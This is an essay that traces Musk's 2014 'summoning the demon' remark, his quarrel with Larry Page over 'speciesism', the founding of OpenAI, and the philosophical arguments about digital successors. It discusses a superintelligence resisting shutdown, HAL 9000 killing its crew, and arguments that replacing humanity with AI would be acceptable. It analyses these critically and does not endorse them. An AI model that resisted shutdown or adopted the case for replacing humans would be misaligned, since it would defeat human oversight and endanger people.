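# Elon Musk's "summoning the demon" remark and his quarrel with Larry Page over "speciesism"

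## The 2014 remark: "we are summoning the demon"

On 24 October 2014 Elon Musk, the head of the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that with artificial intelligence "we're summoning the demon". He has since said many times that Google's co-founder Larry Page called him a "speciesist" for preferring humans to digital minds. Critics of the AI industry cite both episodes as evidence that some people building AI see it as a god or as humanity's successor.

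In 2014 Musk was 43 and ran no AI company. Page was chief executive of Google, which was investing heavily in AI. The two were still friends. The Daily Upside's *Elon*, an op-ed about a later Musk interview, repeats his account of staying at Page's home in Palo Alto and debating AI with him late into the night.

Musk was worried about superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human at nearly every mental task. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom had just published a book, *Superintelligence*, on what might happen if somebody built one. Bostrom argued that such a machine could be dangerous without malice, because almost any goal would give it reasons to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off. He divided the possible safeguards into those that limit what the machine can do, such as sealing it off from the world, and those that shape its goals. On 2 August 2014 Musk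 recommended the book and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes" in a tweet quoted in Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014). The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over?* reports that he also recommended James Barrat's *Our Final Invention*, and attributes his alarm partly to his reading.

Musk was already worried about AI before he did this reading, though. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk traces the worry to a 2012 meeting with Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the London AI company DeepMind. Musk explained that a colony on Mars would preserve humanity if a war or an asteroid ruined the Earth, and Hassabis suggested adding AI to the list of dangers. Musk then put $5 million into DeepMind. Google bought the company in January 2014 after Musk, by Isaacson's account, had tried to arrange a rival purchase. Live Science reports that Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the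 actor Ashton Kutcher also invested $40 million in Vicarious, an AI firm that hoped to build an artificial brain that could think like a person. Musk told CNBC in June 2014 that he wanted to "keep an eye on what's going on with artificial intelligence".

### The question and the answer

Musk made the remark at a symposium for the hundredth anniversary of MIT's department of aeronautics and astronautics, where the head of the department, Jaime Peraire, interviewed him. MIT News reported that nine astronauts who had studied at MIT took the stage the same Friday. *Elon Musk Interviewed at MIT Centennial Celebration, October 2014* lists the subjects as rockets, Mars, Tesla cars and hyperloops (Musk's scheme for very fast trains in tubes). AI came up during the audience's questions, about an hour and seven minutes into the recording.

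The Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to ‘summoning the demon’* prints the exchange at length. The questioner called AI possibly the biggest game-changer ever and asked whether Musk had "any plans to enter the field", what he thought of it, and whether it was close to being ready. Musk did not address his plans, but said that people should be very careful with AI and that if he had to guess at "our biggest existential threat", "it's probably that". He added that he was "increasingly inclined to think that there should be some regulatory oversight", maybe national and international, so that "we don't do something very foolish".

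Musk then said that with AI "we are summoning the demon." He reminded the audience of the stories about a man with a pentagram and holy water: "Yeah, he's sure he can control the demon? Doesn't work out."

The questioner joked that no HAL 9000 would be going to Mars, referring to the computer that kills its crew in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Musk answered that HAL would be easy by comparison, "like a puppy dog". According to Live Science, he was still so caught up in the subject that he had to ask the next person to repeat her question.

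The transcripts differ over his closing words, though the meaning hardly changes. The Daily Dot, Silicon Republic and CSER, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, all have "Doesn't work out". Live Science, whose reporter photographed Musk at the event, has "It doesn't work out". Kedmey (2014), in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’*, a report for TIME that relied on the Washington Post, has "Didn't work out". The agreement of the first three is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because The Daily Dot and Silicon Republic both credit TechCrunch and may have shared a transcript. But Live Science also has the present tense, so "Doesn't work out" is the best reading.

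A bigger distortion came from dropping the hedges. Musk said "if I had to guess", "probably", "inclined to think" and "maybe" before he mentioned the demon. The Christian Science Monitor wrote simply that he had called AI "our biggest existential threat". Digital Trends' *Elon Musk warns MIT students against ‘summoning the demon’ of AI* went further, saying he wanted oversight to stop machines from enslaving humanity, though he had not mentioned enslavement. The same article described AI as a technology Musk wanted nothing to do with, although he had invested in Vicarious and had just passed over a question about his plans.

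### What the comparison asserts

The man in Musk's story trusts his precautions, but they don't work. In the folklore, the pentagram is a barrier against the demon, and the holy water is there in case the barrier fails. Musk's claim is roughly that people who build an AI much more capable than themselves will be wrongly confident that they can control it.

So the remark is a claim about overconfidence. Summoners in such tales usually want a servant, and their mistake is to think they have got one. The man with the pentagram doesn't worship the demon or hope that demons will inherit the Earth, so the remark isn't evidence that AI's builders revere their creation or would like it to replace them.

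The comparison is a weak argument. Musk offered no mechanism or date, and stories about summoning end badly partly because they would be dull if the precautions worked. The word "demon" also implies malice, which Bostrom's argument does not require. And the comparison covers only half of the problem Bostrom had described, because pentagrams and holy water restrain a creature whose wishes are already fixed, while the people who build an AI have at least some influence over what it will want.

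### How people took it

CSER quoted the warning at length and with approval, but it was hardly neutral, since Musk had joined its advisory board some months before. The Christian Science Monitor contrasted Musk's view with that of the technology investor Roger McNamee, who thought that with government surveillance and unwinnable wars to worry about, "worrying about AI is irrelevant". However, McNamee was responding to Musk's CNBC interview in June, before the "demon" remark.

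Weightier objections came from people who worked on AI. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who had directed MIT's AI laboratory, published an essay in November 2014 arguing that AI was a tool and not a threat. He thought it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI in the next few hundred years. He believed that people who were alarmed were confusing real advances in one part of the field with the far harder job of building a machine that has its own intentions. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, said in March 2015 that he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars.

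Brooks and Ng were both arguing that superintelligence was far off. Musk's comparison was about whether people could control a superintelligence once they had one, and neither man claimed that they could. Their arguments also weaken as superintelligence gets closer, and AI has advanced much faster since then than a timetable in centuries would suggest.

Other specialists shared the concern. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the field's standard textbook, had already written a newspaper article in the spring of 2014 with the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. It warned against dismissing superintelligent machines as science fiction. In January 2015 Hawking, Musk and dozens of AI experts signed an open letter that was much calmer than Musk's remark at MIT, which had predicted that control would fail. The letter treated control as a problem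 on which researchers could make progress. It described great potential benefits, including the end of some diseases and of poverty, and called for research into how to avoid building something unsafe or uncontrollable.

### Why Musk built it anyway

The questioner at MIT had asked whether Musk planned to enter the field, and in 2015 he helped found OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT. In July 2023 he launched his own AI company, xAI, and Fortune (2023) reported the news under a headline that recalled his old warnings. The obvious objection is that Musk had compared AI developers to people who summon a demon and fail to control it, yet he went on to develop AI himself.

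Blurred Culture's *Summoning a Demon* summarizes an explanation that Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, gave on a podcast. Yampolskiy remembers Musk as "the biggest opponent of building superintelligence". He says Musk then concluded that others would build it whatever he did, and that only the leading developers would have a say in it. Yampolskiy is an outsider describing Musk's motives, but his account fits what Musk was saying in public. Fox Business' *Elon Musk takes a fatalistic view toward AI* reports that Musk said on Joe Rogan's podcast in 2018 that he had tried to persuade people to slow AI down and regulate it. He now expected it to be "outside of human control", though "not necessarily bad".

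Musk answered the objection in October 2026, in the first episode of Isaacson's podcast *The Builders*. According to TMTPost's *马斯克最新访谈*, a Chinese report, Isaacson told him that he seemed to swing between calling AI a threat to human existence and joining in. Musk replied that there was some chance of such a threat, but that he could do nothing to stop it and could only take part or watch. He said taking part was more interesting and might let him push AI in a good direction. Lenta.ru's *Маск назвал искусственный интеллект экзистенциальной угрозой для человечества* (2026), a Russian report, gives the same answer and reasons.

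Only the second of those reasons concerns safety. It is a serious reason, because if the technology is coming regardless, a careful developer at the front may do more good than a careful observer. But Musk had options besides building AI or watching others build it. He had already used his money to fund safety research and his very large audience to call for regulation. Every other developer can also reason as he did, and each one who does gives the others another rival to cite as a reason to build. In the notes to Hoover Institution's *Hubris, Humility, And The AI Revolution With Walter Isaacson* (2026), an interview recorded after the podcast began, Isaacson describes AI's builders as feeling trapped in a race that none of them can pause.

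The defence therefore holds only if Musk has steered AI more than he has sped it up. He concedes that he sped it up. According to TMTPost, he agreed that OpenAI, and later Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded, accelerated AI, and he called this an unintended consequence. He doesn't sound like a reluctant participant either. *Musk tells Isaacson "AI and robots" will need to fix deficit* (Allen, 2026) reports that in the same interview he looked back on his months working for the US government and thought he should have returned to AI "a little sooner".

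At MIT in 2014, Musk wanted regulators, but by 2026 he thought they moved too slowly to keep up with new models. He proposed that the leading companies talk every week and let competitors test each model a week before release. If a rival found that the model could help someone make a nuclear weapon, the developer would have to fix it before release. He still supports slowing AI development, at least in principle. In *Маск*, a Russian report on the interview, Колиниченко (2026) notes that he has backed the idea.

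Musk has hardly changed his view on control. He asked Isaacson whether people could give orders to something a million times more intelligent than they are, and guessed that it would treat humans much as humans treat chimpanzees in the jungle, mostly by leaving them alone. Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), a looser Chinese version of the conversation, gives the same view in stronger terms. He now places his hope in the AI's character, and wants it to be truth-seeking and curious because he thinks a curious mind would find a universe with people in it more interesting than one without them. He also returned to HAL 9000, which had orders to deliver the astronauts to their destination and to hide the purpose of the trip from them, and satisfied both by killing them. Musk concludes that nobody should force an AI to lie.

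In Bostrom's terms, Musk has given up on restraining the machine and is trying to shape its goals. That makes his conduct more consistent than the objection allows, because he does not claim to have a better way to control it. He must still trust that he can give a superintelligence the character he intends, and that the character will last. He told Isaacson only that he might be able to help.

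## The quarrel with Larry Page: who says what happened

Musk feared one developer in particular, Larry Page, and their late-night arguments about AI began in about 2012. Page called Musk a "speciesist", meaning someone who gives a being's interests less weight merely because of its species or, in this quarrel, merely because it is digital. Some sources spell the word "specieist", "speciest" or "specist". The main accounts of the insult all rely on memory, and they differ on when Page said it and what else he said.

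The best witness is Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who had written the 2014 newspaper article with Hawking and Russell. He was a guest at a party where Musk and Page argued, and he described the evening in his book *Life 3.0* (2017). Isaacson (2023) also tells the story in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, an extract from his biography of Musk. *Ego, fear and money*, a New York Times article by Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023), drew on interviews with more than 80 people, two of whom had been at the party.

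The other accounts are Musk's own. He told the story in several interviews in 2023. *How Elon Musk lost a friend over AI* (Thier, 2023) and *What Elon Musk has said about Ilya Sutskever* (Mollman, 2023) quote those interviews. He told it under oath on 28 April 2026, in his lawsuit against OpenAI. He told it again on 1 December 2026, in the first episode of *God Coded*, a Tablet magazine podcast. Huxiu published selections from that episode in Chinese.

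| Account | Time and place | What Page says, besides the insult | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tegmark, *Life 3.0* (2017) | Napa Valley, 18 July 2015 | Digital life is the next step in evolution and will almost certainly turn out well | Page's exact words |
| Isaacson (2023) | Napa Valley, Musk's 2013 birthday party | A conscious machine would be just as valuable as a human | A named source for the scene |
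| Metz and colleagues (2023) | Napa Valley, July 2015 | Humans will merge with machines, and the best intelligence will win | The names of the two guests |
| Musk, interviews (2023) | Page's house, no date | He wants digital superintelligence as soon as possible | Page's reasons |
| Musk, testimony (April 2026) | 2015 | Human extinction would be "fine" if AI survived | Anyone else who heard it |
| Musk, *God Coded* (December 2026) | Musk's birthday party in Napa Valley, no year | Nothing further | The year, and the remark about extinction |

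### The night in Napa

Musk and his then wife, the actress Talulah Riley, hosted the party. Tegmark and his wife had dinner there with Page and his wife, and they discussed whether machines would necessarily be conscious, a question Page thought was a red herring. Later, after cocktails, Page and Musk began debating the future of AI. The debate ran into the early morning as a growing circle of guests listened and joined in.

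According to Tegmark, Page argued that digital life was the natural and desirable next step in the evolution of the cosmos, and that if people let digital minds be free instead of trying to stop or enslave them, the outcome was almost certain to be good. Tegmark calls this view digital utopianism. Page also thought that life should spread through the galaxy and beyond, and that it could do so only in digital form. He worried mainly that "AI paranoia" would delay all this and that the military might take over AI. Musk kept asking why Page was so confident that digital life wouldn't destroy everything people care about. Tegmark doesn't record an answer, but he writes that Page at times accused Musk of treating some forms of life as inferior just because they were made of silicon instead of carbon.

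"At times" suggests that Page made the charge more than once that night, as part of his argument. In the Times version he makes it once, at the end. Metz and colleagues place the argument by a fire pit next to a swimming pool, on the first night of a three-day party for Musk's 44th birthday. There were more than 30 guests, and some moved closer to listen. Page, who has had trouble with his vocal cords for years, spoke in a whisper. He said that humans would eventually merge with intelligent machines, and that one day many kinds of intelligence would compete for resources and the best would win. Musk answered that in that case humanity was doomed. Page grew frustrated and finally called him a speciesist. Many guests were startled but amused, and saw it as another esoteric Silicon Valley argument.

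The two accounts may not be fully independent. Tegmark could be one of the two unnamed guests in the reporters' article, which describes Page's vision as a "digital utopia", a phrase close to Tegmark's own term. But there is little doubt about the insult itself, because Tegmark was there. Musk was right when he told the television host Tucker Carlson in April 2023, as The Christian Post reports, that "there were witnesses".

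### 2013 or 2015?

Isaacson tells much the same story, with a birthday party in Napa, a passionate debate and the insult. He adds Musk's retort that he was indeed pro-human: "I f-cking like humanity, dude." But he dates the party to 2013.

If the quarrel happened in 2013, it might have helped to cause both Musk's attempt to stop Google from buying DeepMind in January 2014 and his "demon" remark at MIT that October, but if it happened in July 2015, it was too late to have caused either. Isaacson links the quarrel to the sale, writing that Musk was "therefore dismayed" to hear, at the end of 2013, that Google wanted DeepMind.

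The evidence strongly favours 2015. Tegmark gives the exact day, and the Times reporters give the same month. In court Musk also placed the conversation in 2015, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*. In his biography of Musk, Isaacson himself places the 2013 birthday party in Tarrytown, New York, across the country from Napa. Greenspun (2023), a blogger, quotes the passage, in which Riley rented a mock castle for forty friends and Musk damaged a disc in his neck throwing a sumo wrestler. ComingSoon's *Why Does Elon Musk Have a Neck Scar?* summarizes the same scene. Musk could have had a second party in Napa that year, but it is much more likely that Isaacson made a mistake.

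Isaacson's chronology seems wrong on another point too. After the sale, Google set up a safety council for DeepMind, and Musk was a member. Isaacson's order of events implies that the council's only meeting came before Musk met President Obama in May 2015. Metz and colleagues date its first meeting to 14 August 2015.

Musk distrusted Page on AI well before the party. According to Isaacson, Musk raised the dangers "almost obsessively" when he stayed with Page, and in late 2013 he told Demis Hassabis of DeepMind that "the future of AI should not be controlled by Larry". Ashlee Vance's biography of Musk came out in May 2015, two months before the party. Thier quotes Vance's report that Musk feared Page "may very well be working on the end of mankind and some evil AI", if only through naivety. In *God Coded*, Musk says that he used to stay with Page once or twice a month and that they talked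 about AI dozens or even hundreds of times.

Page may well have used the word on other occasions. The Ringer (2026) places the exchange that Musk described in court at Page's home, not at a party. In November 2023, Musk told the podcaster Lex Fridman about the insult right after describing his stays at Page's home. Most likely, the two men disagreed privately for a long time, culminating in an argument in front of guests in July 2015. The private arguments could have influenced Musk's attempt to stop the DeepMind sale and his warning at MIT. They had not ended the friendship by then, since Google helped to invest $1 billion in SpaceX in January 2015.

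### "Fine so long as artificial intelligence survives"

Musk gave a much harsher version in court. According to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* (2026), he testified that he asked Page, "What if AI wipes out all humans?" and that Page replied this would be "fine so long as artificial intelligence survives". Musk said he told Page that was insane, and Page called him a speciesist.

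Musk is the only source for that reply about extinction. Tegmark, the Times reporters and Isaacson don't report it, although Isaacson interviewed Musk at length. It does not appear in what Thier and Mollman quote from the 2023 interviews, where Musk complains that Page was "cavalier" and "did not care about AI safety". In *God Coded*, seven months after the trial, Musk says only that the man running Google seemed not to care whether humans survived, which is Musk's own inference. Huxiu printed selections, so Musk may have said more.

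It counts in Musk's favour that he was under oath, when lying would have been a crime. Page was whispering in Napa, so the guests could have missed a sentence. Page could also have said it in one of the many conversations no one else heard.

But Musk was recalling an exchange from about eleven years earlier, in a lawsuit where it helped his case to show that he had founded OpenAI to protect humanity. *At his OpenAI trial, Musk relitigates an old friendship*, a TechCrunch article, points out his interest in the case. The jury had to decide whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed a charitable mission, and it did not need to decide what Page had said.

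Tegmark's omission counts against Musk's account as well. Tegmark was already campaigning for AI safety and thought Page "seemed outnumbered" that night, so he would probably have remembered a remark like that. Musk also told Fridman in 2023 that he would like to be friends with Page again, which is surprising if Page had told him that everyone's death would be fine.

Musk may not have invented the remark. Tegmark describes what Page expected to happen, whereas Musk's question was about what Page would think if things went badly. Someone can be almost certain that digital minds will treat people well and still believe that a universe with digital minds and no people would be worth having. In Isaacson's account, Page said something close to this, that consciousness in a machine would be just as valuable and that machines overtaking humans would simply be the next stage of evolution. In the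 Times version, the best intelligence wins, which also allows for humans losing. During an argument, Musk could easily have heard "a future without humans might still be good" as "it would be fine if AI killed us all". Those are very different claims, and only Musk attributes anything like the second to Page.

According to Roytburg, Musk testified that Page had predicted AI would bring utopia, so even in court Musk didn't portray Page as hoping for a catastrophe.

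Page has not publicly given his version of the argument. TechCrunch noted after the testimony that he hadn't commented, and his silence is not evidence for either side. At a TED event in 2014, he explained why he would sooner give his money to Musk than to charity, praising Musk's plan to go to Mars "to back up humanity" and calling it "a worthy goal". That seems at odds with indifference to human survival, but the remark had nothing to do with AI.

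### What ended the friendship

Musk has blamed the end of the friendship on both the insult and his recruitment of Ilya Sutskever, a leading Google researcher who became OpenAI's chief scientist. Metz and colleagues quote him calling the insult "the last straw", and he used the phrase again in *God Coded*. But he told Fridman that "the breaking of the friendship was over OpenAI" and that "the key moment was recruiting Ilya Sutskever".

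Musk told Fridman that he and Hassabis competed for Sutskever, who went back and forth between them. In court he said that Page and Google's other founder, Sergey Brin, had also tried repeatedly to keep Sutskever. OpenAI won with a salary of $1.9 million and a large starting bonus, according to Thier. Musk told Isaacson that Page "felt betrayed" and "refused to hang out with me anymore", and he testified that after the hire Page "refused to speak to me ever again".

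Both explanations can be true, because the two men may have had different reasons for the break. In *God Coded*, the insult persuades Musk that someone has to counterbalance Google. Page had reason to resent losing Sutskever, but not to be hurt by an insult he had delivered himself.

The timing is less clear. Metz and colleagues write that the two men stopped speaking soon after the party, but they and Isaacson both report that the men attended the DeepMind council's meeting about a month later. Fox Business' *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'*, following Isaacson, reports that they barely spoke after OpenAI's launch in December 2015. That date fits the hiring better than the insult as the cause of the break. Still, the account of Page's feelings comes from Musk, and Page might give another reason.

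### Does OpenAI exist because of an insult?

Musk told the jury that "the reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'speciesist.'" Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* calls this an "oft-told story". The dates count against his account if he means the night in Napa.

On 25 May 2015, almost eight weeks before the party, Sam Altman, who then ran the startup incubator Y Combinator, emailed Musk that it was almost definitely impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of the founders' correspondence, includes the message. On 24 June Altman sent Musk a plan for a lab whose leadership would include the two of them, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar of eBay and Dustin Moskovitz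 of Facebook, a line-up that the jury also saw, according to Courthouse News' *Musk takes the stand in AI war against Altman*. Musk replied the same day that he agreed with all of it, more than three weeks before he and Page argued by the pool.

The insult could still have mattered. Page might have used the word earlier, in private, or the scene in Napa might have made Musk determined to carry out a plan he had already approved. A few weeks after the party, Musk had dinner with Altman and several researchers, and Metz and colleagues trace OpenAI's creation to that dinner. Musk also did a great deal to get the lab started, contributing money and recruiting Sutskever, but he had reasons to do so besides the insult.

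Google's dominance in AI also worried Musk. He told Fridman that after buying DeepMind, Google had "probably two-thirds of all the AI researchers in the world" and practically unlimited money and computing power. He made a similar point in court, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Elon Musk takes stand in trial vs. Sam Altman* (2026). Page's attitude made this dominance more alarming to Musk, but he would have had reason to worry even if Page had never insulted him. OpenAI's original design was a response to Google as a company. Musk told CNBC in 2023 that he had asked himself what the opposite of Google would be, and had settled on an open-source nonprofit.

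Musk had also lost DeepMind to Google. He had tried hard to prevent this, and at a Los Angeles party he and the investor Luke Nosek spent an hour in an upstairs closet on a Skype call with Hassabis. Metz and colleagues write that Musk built his own lab because he was convinced that Page was wrong and angry about losing DeepMind. He had tried to get AI regulated as well. He says that he warned Obama about AI in May 2015 and came away thinking that the president understood the danger but would not act on it. This account too depends largely on Musk's word. In cross-examination, OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, asked him whether anyone else had ever claimed that the meeting was about AI safety.

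Savitt suggested a less flattering motive. Axios reports that through hours of questioning he implied that Musk worried more about safety whenever someone else was in charge. Musk's later actions lend this some support. In late 2017, according to four people who spoke to Metz and colleagues, he planned to take control of OpenAI, turn it into a commercial operation and join it with Tesla. This is weaker evidence of his motives in 2015, when he backed a nonprofit that was supposed to share its work with everyone. But Musk could easily have wanted to control AI himself and also sincerely feared what Page would do with it, and his remark to Hassabis in 2013 that Larry should not control the future of AI is consistent with both.

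## Is it a prejudice to prefer humans to digital minds?

Page's insult came from the animal rights movement. The British psychologist Richard Ryder coined "speciesism" in 1970 while campaigning against experiments on animals, and the philosopher Peter Singer made it famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975). Singer defined it as "a prejudice or attitude of bias" towards the interests of one's own species and against those of others (quoted in *Science and Speciesism*). The word was meant to recall racism and sexism, and Singer's *All Animals Are Equal* (1974), an early version of his argument, begins with the Black Liberation movement.

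Singer argues that because people differ in intelligence, strength and much else, their equality can't depend on their being alike. *Speciesism and the Idea of Equality* quotes his conclusion that equality is "a moral ideal, not a simple assertion of fact". The ideal is to give comparable interests equal weight, and Singer sees no reason to limit it to humans. A pig has an interest in not suffering, so its pain matters as much as similar pain in a human. But he does not conclude that killing a pig is as serious as killing a person who has plans for the future.

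Page applied the word to a different boundary, the one between substrates, which are the materials a mind can run on, such as brain tissue or silicon. Few people doubt that pigs feel pain, because their nervous systems and reactions to injury are much like a human's, but it is an open question whether any computer could feel anything. The machines Page defended might also one day have power over people, unlike the animals Singer defended, which are at people's mercy.

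Singer's argument against speciesism supports Page less than he may have wanted. Singer argues that greater intelligence doesn't entitle some humans to more consideration than others, and by the same reasoning a superintelligence wouldn't deserve more consideration than a human. Page reportedly expected the best intelligence to win, but Singer's argument doesn't show that this would be a good outcome.

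In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky propose a principle of substrate non-discrimination, which holds that two beings have the same moral status if they have "the same functionality and the same conscious experience" and differ only in substrate. They compare rejecting this principle to racism, since the difference between silicon and carbon matters, in itself, no more than skin colour. They add that the principle does not imply that a digital computer could be conscious, and that substrate would matter if it affected what a being could feel or do.

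Both authors agree with Page that nobody should look down on a mind for being made of silicon, but neither is a digital utopian. They share Musk's fear of what such a mind might do. Bostrom wrote *Superintelligence*, which Musk recommended in 2014, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, has spent decades warning that a superintelligent machine could wipe out humanity.

### Page's argument, step by step

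Going by what Isaacson and Tegmark report, Page's reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. A machine could have what people value in human consciousness.
2. If it did, its consciousness would be just as valuable as a human's.
3. The machines that succeed humanity will have it.
4. All that matters about the future is how much of this value it contains, not who has it.
5. So it does not matter if machines succeed humanity.

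Isaacson reports Page saying something close to the first two premises and the conclusion. Isaacson's account doesn't include the third and fourth premises, but the conclusion doesn't follow without them.

The third premise is a prediction, and the "could" in the first premise doesn't support it. A superintelligence might do everything a person can do yet feel nothing. In that case, its takeover would end what the first two premises treat as valuable.

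Yet Page, according to Tegmark, considered the question of machine consciousness a distraction. Perhaps he meant that some machines would be conscious, and that this was enough. Or he may have valued life and intelligence whether or not anyone feels anything. The second view would support his conclusion even if machines felt nothing, but it would undermine his charge of speciesism. On Singer's account, a being that feels nothing has no interests, so Musk could not have been giving its interests too little weight.

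### Replacing eight billion people

The fourth premise contains a bigger hidden leap, because the quarrel conflates the claim that a digital mind with experiences like a person's has the same moral standing as a person with the claim that replacing humanity with such minds would be no loss. The first does not entail the second. Norwegians and Danes have equal moral standing, but killing every Norwegian would be a catastrophe even if an equal number of happy Danes later came into the world.

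Suppose that 8 billion people each have forty good years left. They all die painlessly overnight and are replaced by 8 billion digital minds, all certainly conscious and each with forty equally good years ahead. If only total welfare counts, the swap makes no difference, because both outcomes contain 320 billion good years. If 80 billion digital minds replace them instead, the total rises to 3.2 trillion. On that view, replacement is ten times as good as carrying on, and anyone who could bring it about ought to do so.

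The answer changes if only the loss to existing people counts. They lose 320 billion good years, and the digital minds' happiness doesn't make up for it, because nobody would have missed out if those minds had never been created. The loss is the same whether 8 billion or 80 billion digital minds follow.

Counting both existing people and new minds, but giving existing people more weight, is an unstable compromise. Suppose a year taken from an existing person counts five times as much as a year given to a new mind. The loss then equals 1.6 trillion years given to new minds, which 8 billion digital minds can't make up for but 80 billion can. A heavier weight only raises the number of minds required, and digital minds may be cheap to copy.

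In *Are animals – and persons – morally "replaceable"?*, the Oxford philosopher Jeff McMahan (2025) finds the same weakness in Singer's own position. Singer holds that persons are not replaceable because death frustrates their desire to go on living. McMahan answers that enough new happiness would still outweigh that desire unless the desire had absolute priority. But if existing desires had that kind of priority over new happiness, it would be wrong to have children, since every child will have some desires that go unmet. McMahan agrees that persons are irreplaceable but thinks there must be another reason. One candidate is a right to life, which is not something to be added up along with happiness and desires.

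In *Ethical Principles in the Creation of Artificial Minds*, Bostrom (2001) says that a mind's substrate is morally irrelevant and calls "carbon-chauvinism" objectionable on the same grounds as racism. His next principle is that the interests of existing people should guide the creation of new beings, and that nobody should create beings they expect to harm those interests. *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* goes further on moral standing, arguing that people would probably owe more to human-grade AIs than to human strangers. Even that would be a duty to treat such AIs well, not a duty for humans to disappear to make room for them.

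The argument for replacement is harder to reject if nobody is killed. Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* argues that people have a strong moral reason to provide a significantly better world for future generations if they would have to sacrifice comparatively little. It concludes that humanity should engineer its own extinction so that the planet's resources can go to artificial creatures with better lives. If people stopped having children, nobody would need to die early. People would still lose something, since most want their families and unfinished projects to outlast them, and growing old in a dwindling population would be bleak. But those losses are much smaller than 320 billion years of life, and it is less obvious that they outweigh 80 billion good lives.

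*Eigenism* (2026) replies that new lives gain moral weight through their connection to lives that already exist, so a vast number of generic AIs would add relatively little. This argument doesn't depend on losses, and it helps to explain why a successor that remembered humanity seems better than one that didn't. But it is too strict as an account of who matters, because a stranger in agony on the far side of the galaxy would matter even without any connection to Earth.

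Artificial successors need not replace anyone, either. *AI Successors Worth Creating?* discusses a proposal by Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça, who see them as insurance in case humanity dies out anyway. Musk could accept that without giving up his preference for humans, since he defends his Mars colony as insurance too.

### "Pro-human"

Musk gave Page two different answers. According to Isaacson, he said that human consciousness was a precious flicker of light in the universe and that people should not let it go out. Page thought this was sentimental, and he had a good reply, which was that the light stays on if machines are conscious too. Musk also accepted the label "speciesist" and said he was pro-human.

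The British philosopher Bernard Williams wrote the best-known defence of that second answer, *The Human Prejudice* (Williams, 2006). He argues that nothing is important to the universe as a whole. Things are important only from somebody's point of view, and people have a human one. People who prefer humans are therefore claiming only that humans matter more "to us", not that they matter more absolutely. When people hear that there are human beings in a burning building, they send help without asking how intelligent or self-aware the victims are, because "It's a human being" is reason enough. Racists, by contrast, had to invent further reasons when challenged, such as the supposed intellectual weakness of black people. Williams admits that this difference doesn't prove that the preference for humans is innocent.

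His argument also counts against Page, who called digital life the natural next step in cosmic evolution, because if the universe has no point of view, it has no preference about what comes next.

Williams then imagines benevolent aliens who are better than humans at running peaceful societies. They offer to painlessly rid people of their prejudices and some of their cultural peculiarities. They might even conclude that this part of the universe will never improve until humans are gone. Anyone who has renounced all loyalty to the species would struggle to object, because their reluctance might be one more prejudice. Williams thinks "Which side are you on?" is the only question left at that point.

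*A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau, 2016) quotes Singer's reply: "I'm on the side that does what is right." Singer thinks it far-fetched that a fair-minded judge would decide that humans had to be removed. But he would accept that decision if removing humans really were the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery.

The bioethicist Julian Savulescu objects that species is an arbitrary category. He expects that people wouldn't be very bothered to discover that half the population is made of silicon. Grau, who defends Williams, replies that they would still think of their silicon neighbours as human, because the everyday idea of a human being has little to do with chemistry or genes. That is a fair defence of Williams, but it makes him less useful to Musk, because if a silicon neighbour can be human in the sense that matters, loyalty to humanity is no reason to exclude a mind merely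 because it is digital.

The strongest reply comes from McMahan, a former student of Williams. In the memoir *Bernard Williams*, he accepts that special relationships can justify doing more for some people than for others. A parent may put her own child first, but her reason not to kill a stranger is hardly weaker than her reason not to kill her child. He adds that belonging to the same species is a weak relationship, closer to sharing a race than to being someone's parent. McMahan was writing about animals, but his distinction between helping and harming also applies to machines. Being pro-human might justify rescuing people before digital minds, or declining to build successors at all, but not tormenting a conscious machine.

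The rule that loyalty to one's own kind doesn't excuse harming outsiders also protects people. Digital minds may not wipe out humanity for the sake of their own kind, and their human admirers may not do it for them. In Napa, Musk worried that digital life would destroy everything people care about. Nobody has to favour the human species to oppose that, so he mostly didn't need the "speciesist" label he accepted. Someone who counts only total welfare will reject the rule when enough welfare is at stake, but their objection to Musk is then that he isn't a utilitarian, which is not a prejudice. He needs to appeal to loyalty to the species only when opposing a peaceful replacement like Shiller's.

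### Conditions for a successor

The blogger Scott Alexander took the quarrel as his starting point in Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024). He had thought an unbridgeable gap in values divided the two sides, but found he could imagine futures that would put him on either side. In one, AIs with recognizable hopes and dreams live peacefully alongside people, then colonize the galaxy, squabble about politics and remember humanity fondly. In the other, an unconscious machine kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips.

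Alexander would want a successor to be conscious, but he isn't sure it would be. Consciousness in humans seems to go with brain waves, and existing AIs have nothing resembling them. He would be more willing to accept many distinct individuals than something like a hive mind. He also cares about art, philosophy and curiosity, which might not survive in an AI ruthlessly optimized for one goal. A paperclip maximizer, for example, would study physics to make more paperclips but would have no use for music.

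Alexander doubts that people can avoid the choice by merging with machines, as Page reportedly expected. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, grandmasters working with chess programs could beat the programs alone, but now the human adds nothing. Alexander expects any similar period for AI in general to end before merging becomes possible.

He thinks none of this will turn out well by default. Making a successor that people could be proud of would take the same work as making one they could trust to decide humanity's fate. He sides with Musk on this point, against Page's optimism.

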